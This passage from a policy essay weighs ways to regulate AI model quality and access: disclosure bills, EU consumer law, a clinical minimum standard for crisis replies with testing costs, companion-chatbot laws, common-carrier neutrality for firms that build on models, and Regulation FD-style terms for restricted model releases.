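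The bill would not require an app to say which model answered or when a fallback took over. It also covers models rather than plans, so a user would have to find out which model a plan includes and then look up its results. A company could publish the results inside a longer technical document that few users would open. Still, disclosure may be the most likely of the four kinds of rule to be adopted. AI companies have asked for one federal transparency standard instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*.

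Existing consumer law covers some cases. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out in its response to the agency's proposed policy on AI. A company that secretly supplied a weaker model than the one it advertised might break that law, but a company that openly sells a weaker model isn't deceiving anyone. In a proposed class action, two users accuse the AI search company Perplexity of sharply cutting its service partway through fixed-term subscriptions without notice, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. A win would help protect what subscribers have paid for but do little for free users.

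EU law goes further on changes to a service. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a company that changes a continuing service needs a valid reason set out in the contract and must inform the customer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the customer is entitled to advance notice and can usually leave without charge. The directive also covers many free services that people get in exchange for personal data. But it doesn't address differences between plans, and the right to leave is of little use to people on a free plan.

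The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would update consumer rules that predate subscription-based digital services. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban might cover an app that hid a switch to a weaker model, but the Act's provisions on deceptive design and personalised pricing don't mention differences in quality between plans. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

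### A minimum standard for emergencies

A common minimum would require every model a company offers, including its fallback models, to respond safely to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or a medical emergency. The psychosis study gives the clearest reason for this minimum. The paid model shouldn't set the standard, because clinicians in that study found all three versions unacceptable.

A regulator could have clinicians write test messages, keep them secret and set a pass mark. The test would also need ordinary messages, because otherwise a company could pass by refusing every health question or sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

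Testing for rare failures takes many messages. If a model handles all of n test messages safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that handled all 79 of the study's psychotic messages safely could still fail almost 4% of the time. Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand would take about 3,000 messages without a failure. If clinicians spent three minutes on each reply, checking 3,000 replies would take 150 hours for every new model.

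A company could meet the standard by training its free model better or by sending dangerous conversations to a stronger one. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In October it estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and about 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania.

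The next table estimates how much such a system might add to a company's costs. It uses the figures given earlier from Google's developer prices, 0.9 cents for a short answer from Hydrogen and about 40 cents for a long one from Carbon.

| Messages sent to the stronger model | Number in 10,000 | Cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $90 |
| Real crises only | 6 | $92 |
| Real crises and 1% of other messages by mistake | 106 | $132 |
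| All | 10,000 | about $4,000 |

Sending real crisis messages to a stronger model would add about 3% to the cost, but a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a hundred would add 47%. Only about 1 in 18 of the messages it sent on would be a real crisis. Covering medical emergencies would add more messages. A stronger model also may not respond better, as GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm results showed, so the rule should set a required result and let the company choose the method.

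The most serious objection is that companies might shrink or drop the free tier instead of improving it. Something similar has happened with childcare. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011), Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found that stricter US state rules reduced the number of childcare centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised quality, mostly in richer areas.

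The invented example of the professional and the casual user shows when this might happen with AI. If a minimum standard raised the weaker model's value to the professional in case 2 from $14 to more than $19, the company would earn more by selling only the full model, and the casual user would lose access. A broad standard that made the weaker model good at long documents could have that effect. A narrow standard that required better replies to someone with chest pain would hardly change what a professional will pay for the full model. It would raise the cost of running the weaker model, but the company would keep selling that model until the cost rose from $1 a month to more than $6. A narrow standard is therefore much less likely than a broad one to shrink the free tier.

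State laws on companion chatbots come closest to such a minimum. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), three lawyers report that all 12 laws require operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Several also cover dangers such as eating disorders, violence to others or severe emotional crises. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

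These duties apply to operators for free and paid users alike. But most of the laws cover only chatbots that act like people and keep up a relationship over time, so they may not apply to a general assistant. They also require a procedure rather than a result, so a company could use the same procedure on two models and get worse replies from one. Oregon comes closest to a clinical standard by requiring operators to follow clinical best practice when a user stays suicidal after a referral. California requires operators to publish their procedure, according to the California State Assembly. Two California bills would add independent audits of companion chatbots, and each had passed one chamber by August, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). An auditor could run the same tests on the free and paid versions.

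A newer New York law could narrow what companies offer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it bans 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including flattery and encouraging self-harm. Operators can comply by removing the affected features for everyone in the state or by checking ages (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it is too early to know which they will choose.

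### Equal treatment for firms that build on the models

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose barring AI companies from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. They want to protect firms that pay to build products on a model, because the model's owner often sells a competing product.

The main example is Windsurf, a coding agent whose users could choose Anthropic's Claude among other models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. One of Anthropic's founders explained that it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding agent. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors.

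The proposal borrows from the law on common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve the public on equal terms. According to Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important*, they must behave in a "just and reasonable" manner and give access to their networks without discrimination. English courts have placed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report that includes a draft US law.

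The draft adapts a section of the Communications Act of 1934. It would ban unjust or unreasonable differences in charges, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to model versions between "similarly situated" customers. When computing power is short, a company couldn't favour its own products or firms it has invested in. It also couldn't charge customers for switching to a rival's model or use a customer's private business data to compete with it. It could still refuse service to prevent fraud or security threats.

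This would change little for a tenant on a free plan. Ramzanali and Rajan would still let companies sell different tiers at different prices, provided the tiers don't discriminate unjustly. A railway with a common-carrier duty could likewise sell first-class and third-class tickets, as long as anyone could buy either.

Individuals could benefit indirectly. If a housing charity built an advice service on Claude, Anthropic couldn't slow the service down to promote its own legal assistant. The draft would also make companies publish their quality-of-service policies, including who gets priority. Users could learn from these policies when to expect a weaker model, although few would read them.

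A strict reading could also hurt free users. OpenAI lets people chat with Luna free in its own app, while a firm that runs a rival chat app on Luna pays for every token and might argue that OpenAI is favouring its own product. A court might rule that an app's users and a firm buying tokens aren't similarly situated, but if the firm won, OpenAI could comply by cutting the free plan. The draft also bans bundling a model with products the model doesn't need, which could affect Google's plans that include storage and YouTube.

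Competition may make the rule less necessary, because a firm that loses access to one model can switch to another, or to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. Windsurf, for example, offered more than 20 models. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market is concentrated, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receiving 88% of spending on direct access to models. They also argue that even a brief lead can do lasting damage to firms that depend on the leader. That is plausible for a start-up whose customers expect the best model, but less so for an advice service that could work nearly as well with another one.

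The rule would probably also lead to years of litigation over what counts as "similarly situated" and "unreasonable". US regulators have repeatedly changed their minds on net neutrality, the same principle applied to internet providers, and a federal appeals court struck down the latest national rules in January 2025. The proposed rule for AI models is not yet law anywhere. The EU's Digital Markets Act already stops the largest online platforms from favouring their own services in many cases, but the Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler.

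### Terms for restricted releases

The draft law covers access to versions of a model, so a small security firm could complain if Anthropic refused it access to Mythos but gave access to a similar competitor. Anthropic could cite the security exception, and a court would then have to judge each refusal. Published terms would settle more of these disputes in advance.

A rule could require a company to publish who qualifies for a restricted model, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons when it refuses. It could end a restriction after a set period unless the company publicly justifies extending it. It could also reserve places for public-interest users, such as town hospitals and university researchers, with technical help for those who lack the staff to use the model. These terms address the problem that large American firms got early access while others had no clear way to apply.

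A fixed end date for restrictions would be unwise, because a model may still be dangerous in the wrong hands when that date arrives. But a company should have to explain any restriction that lasts longer than six to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity.

US companies used to give some analysts and large investors important news before telling the public, often in closed conference calls. The Securities and Exchange Commission banned this in 2000 with Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure". A company that deliberately gives such information to investors or analysts must publish it at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly, generally within 24 hours.

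In *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (2003), Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang found that companies published substantially more forecasts and other forward-looking information after Regulation FD took effect, although critics had predicted that they would say less to everyone. Analysts' forecasts got no less accurate. Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov found in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (2004) that analysts' reports moved share prices 28% less than before, which suggests that analysts had lost some of their private information.

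Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira reported in 2007 that the rule hurt small firms, especially those with complex information to communicate, because they lost analyst coverage and had to pay more to raise capital. However, these before-and-after studies cover a period when technology shares were collapsing.

*What Are We Meeting For?* (2015), by David Solomon and Eugene Soltes, studied records of private meetings between one listed company's managers and its investors. Hedge funds that had met the managers still made better-timed trades in the company's shares, even though Regulation FD was in force. Published rules for AI models might similarly leave some users with better informal advice from the developer than others.

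Regulation FD can't apply to models unchanged, because releasing every model to everyone at once would end defenders' head start. It fits best where a company has no security reason to choose its customers, as with ordinary business use of GPT-5.6 Sol during OpenAI's preview.

One of the regulation's exceptions offers a way to handle the harder cases. A company may share news privately with people who agree to keep it confidential, and insider trading law then generally bars them from trading on it. Early users of a restricted model could similarly agree to use it only to find and fix security flaws until competitors can get it too. The developer could partly check this, because the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. But checking would mean reading records of sensitive security work, and some organisations might refuse to allow that.

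The strongest objection to such terms is that a company could avoid them by keeping a model internal. Regulation FD has a similar gap, since it doesn't require companies to release news they have told nobody. The studies of Regulation FD are mildly reassuring, because most companies kept communicating with investors. But public companies need investors' attention, while an AI company may profit from using its best model itself. Light duties, such as publishing criteria and giving reasons, should be less likely than a short time limit to lead companies to keep models internal.

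As of December 2026, no law appears to set such terms. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but not how they choose who gets access. Anthropic's verification programmes for Mythos already let organisations apply, although the company can change them at any time.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for reserving public-interest places. Researchers can apply to national regulators for access to data held by the largest online platforms. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The regulator decides who qualifies, so a platform can't reserve access for researchers it likes. A regulator could do the same for restricted AI models, but it would need enough technical staff to judge security risks quickly. Otherwise,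 applicants would spend much of the head start waiting for a decision.
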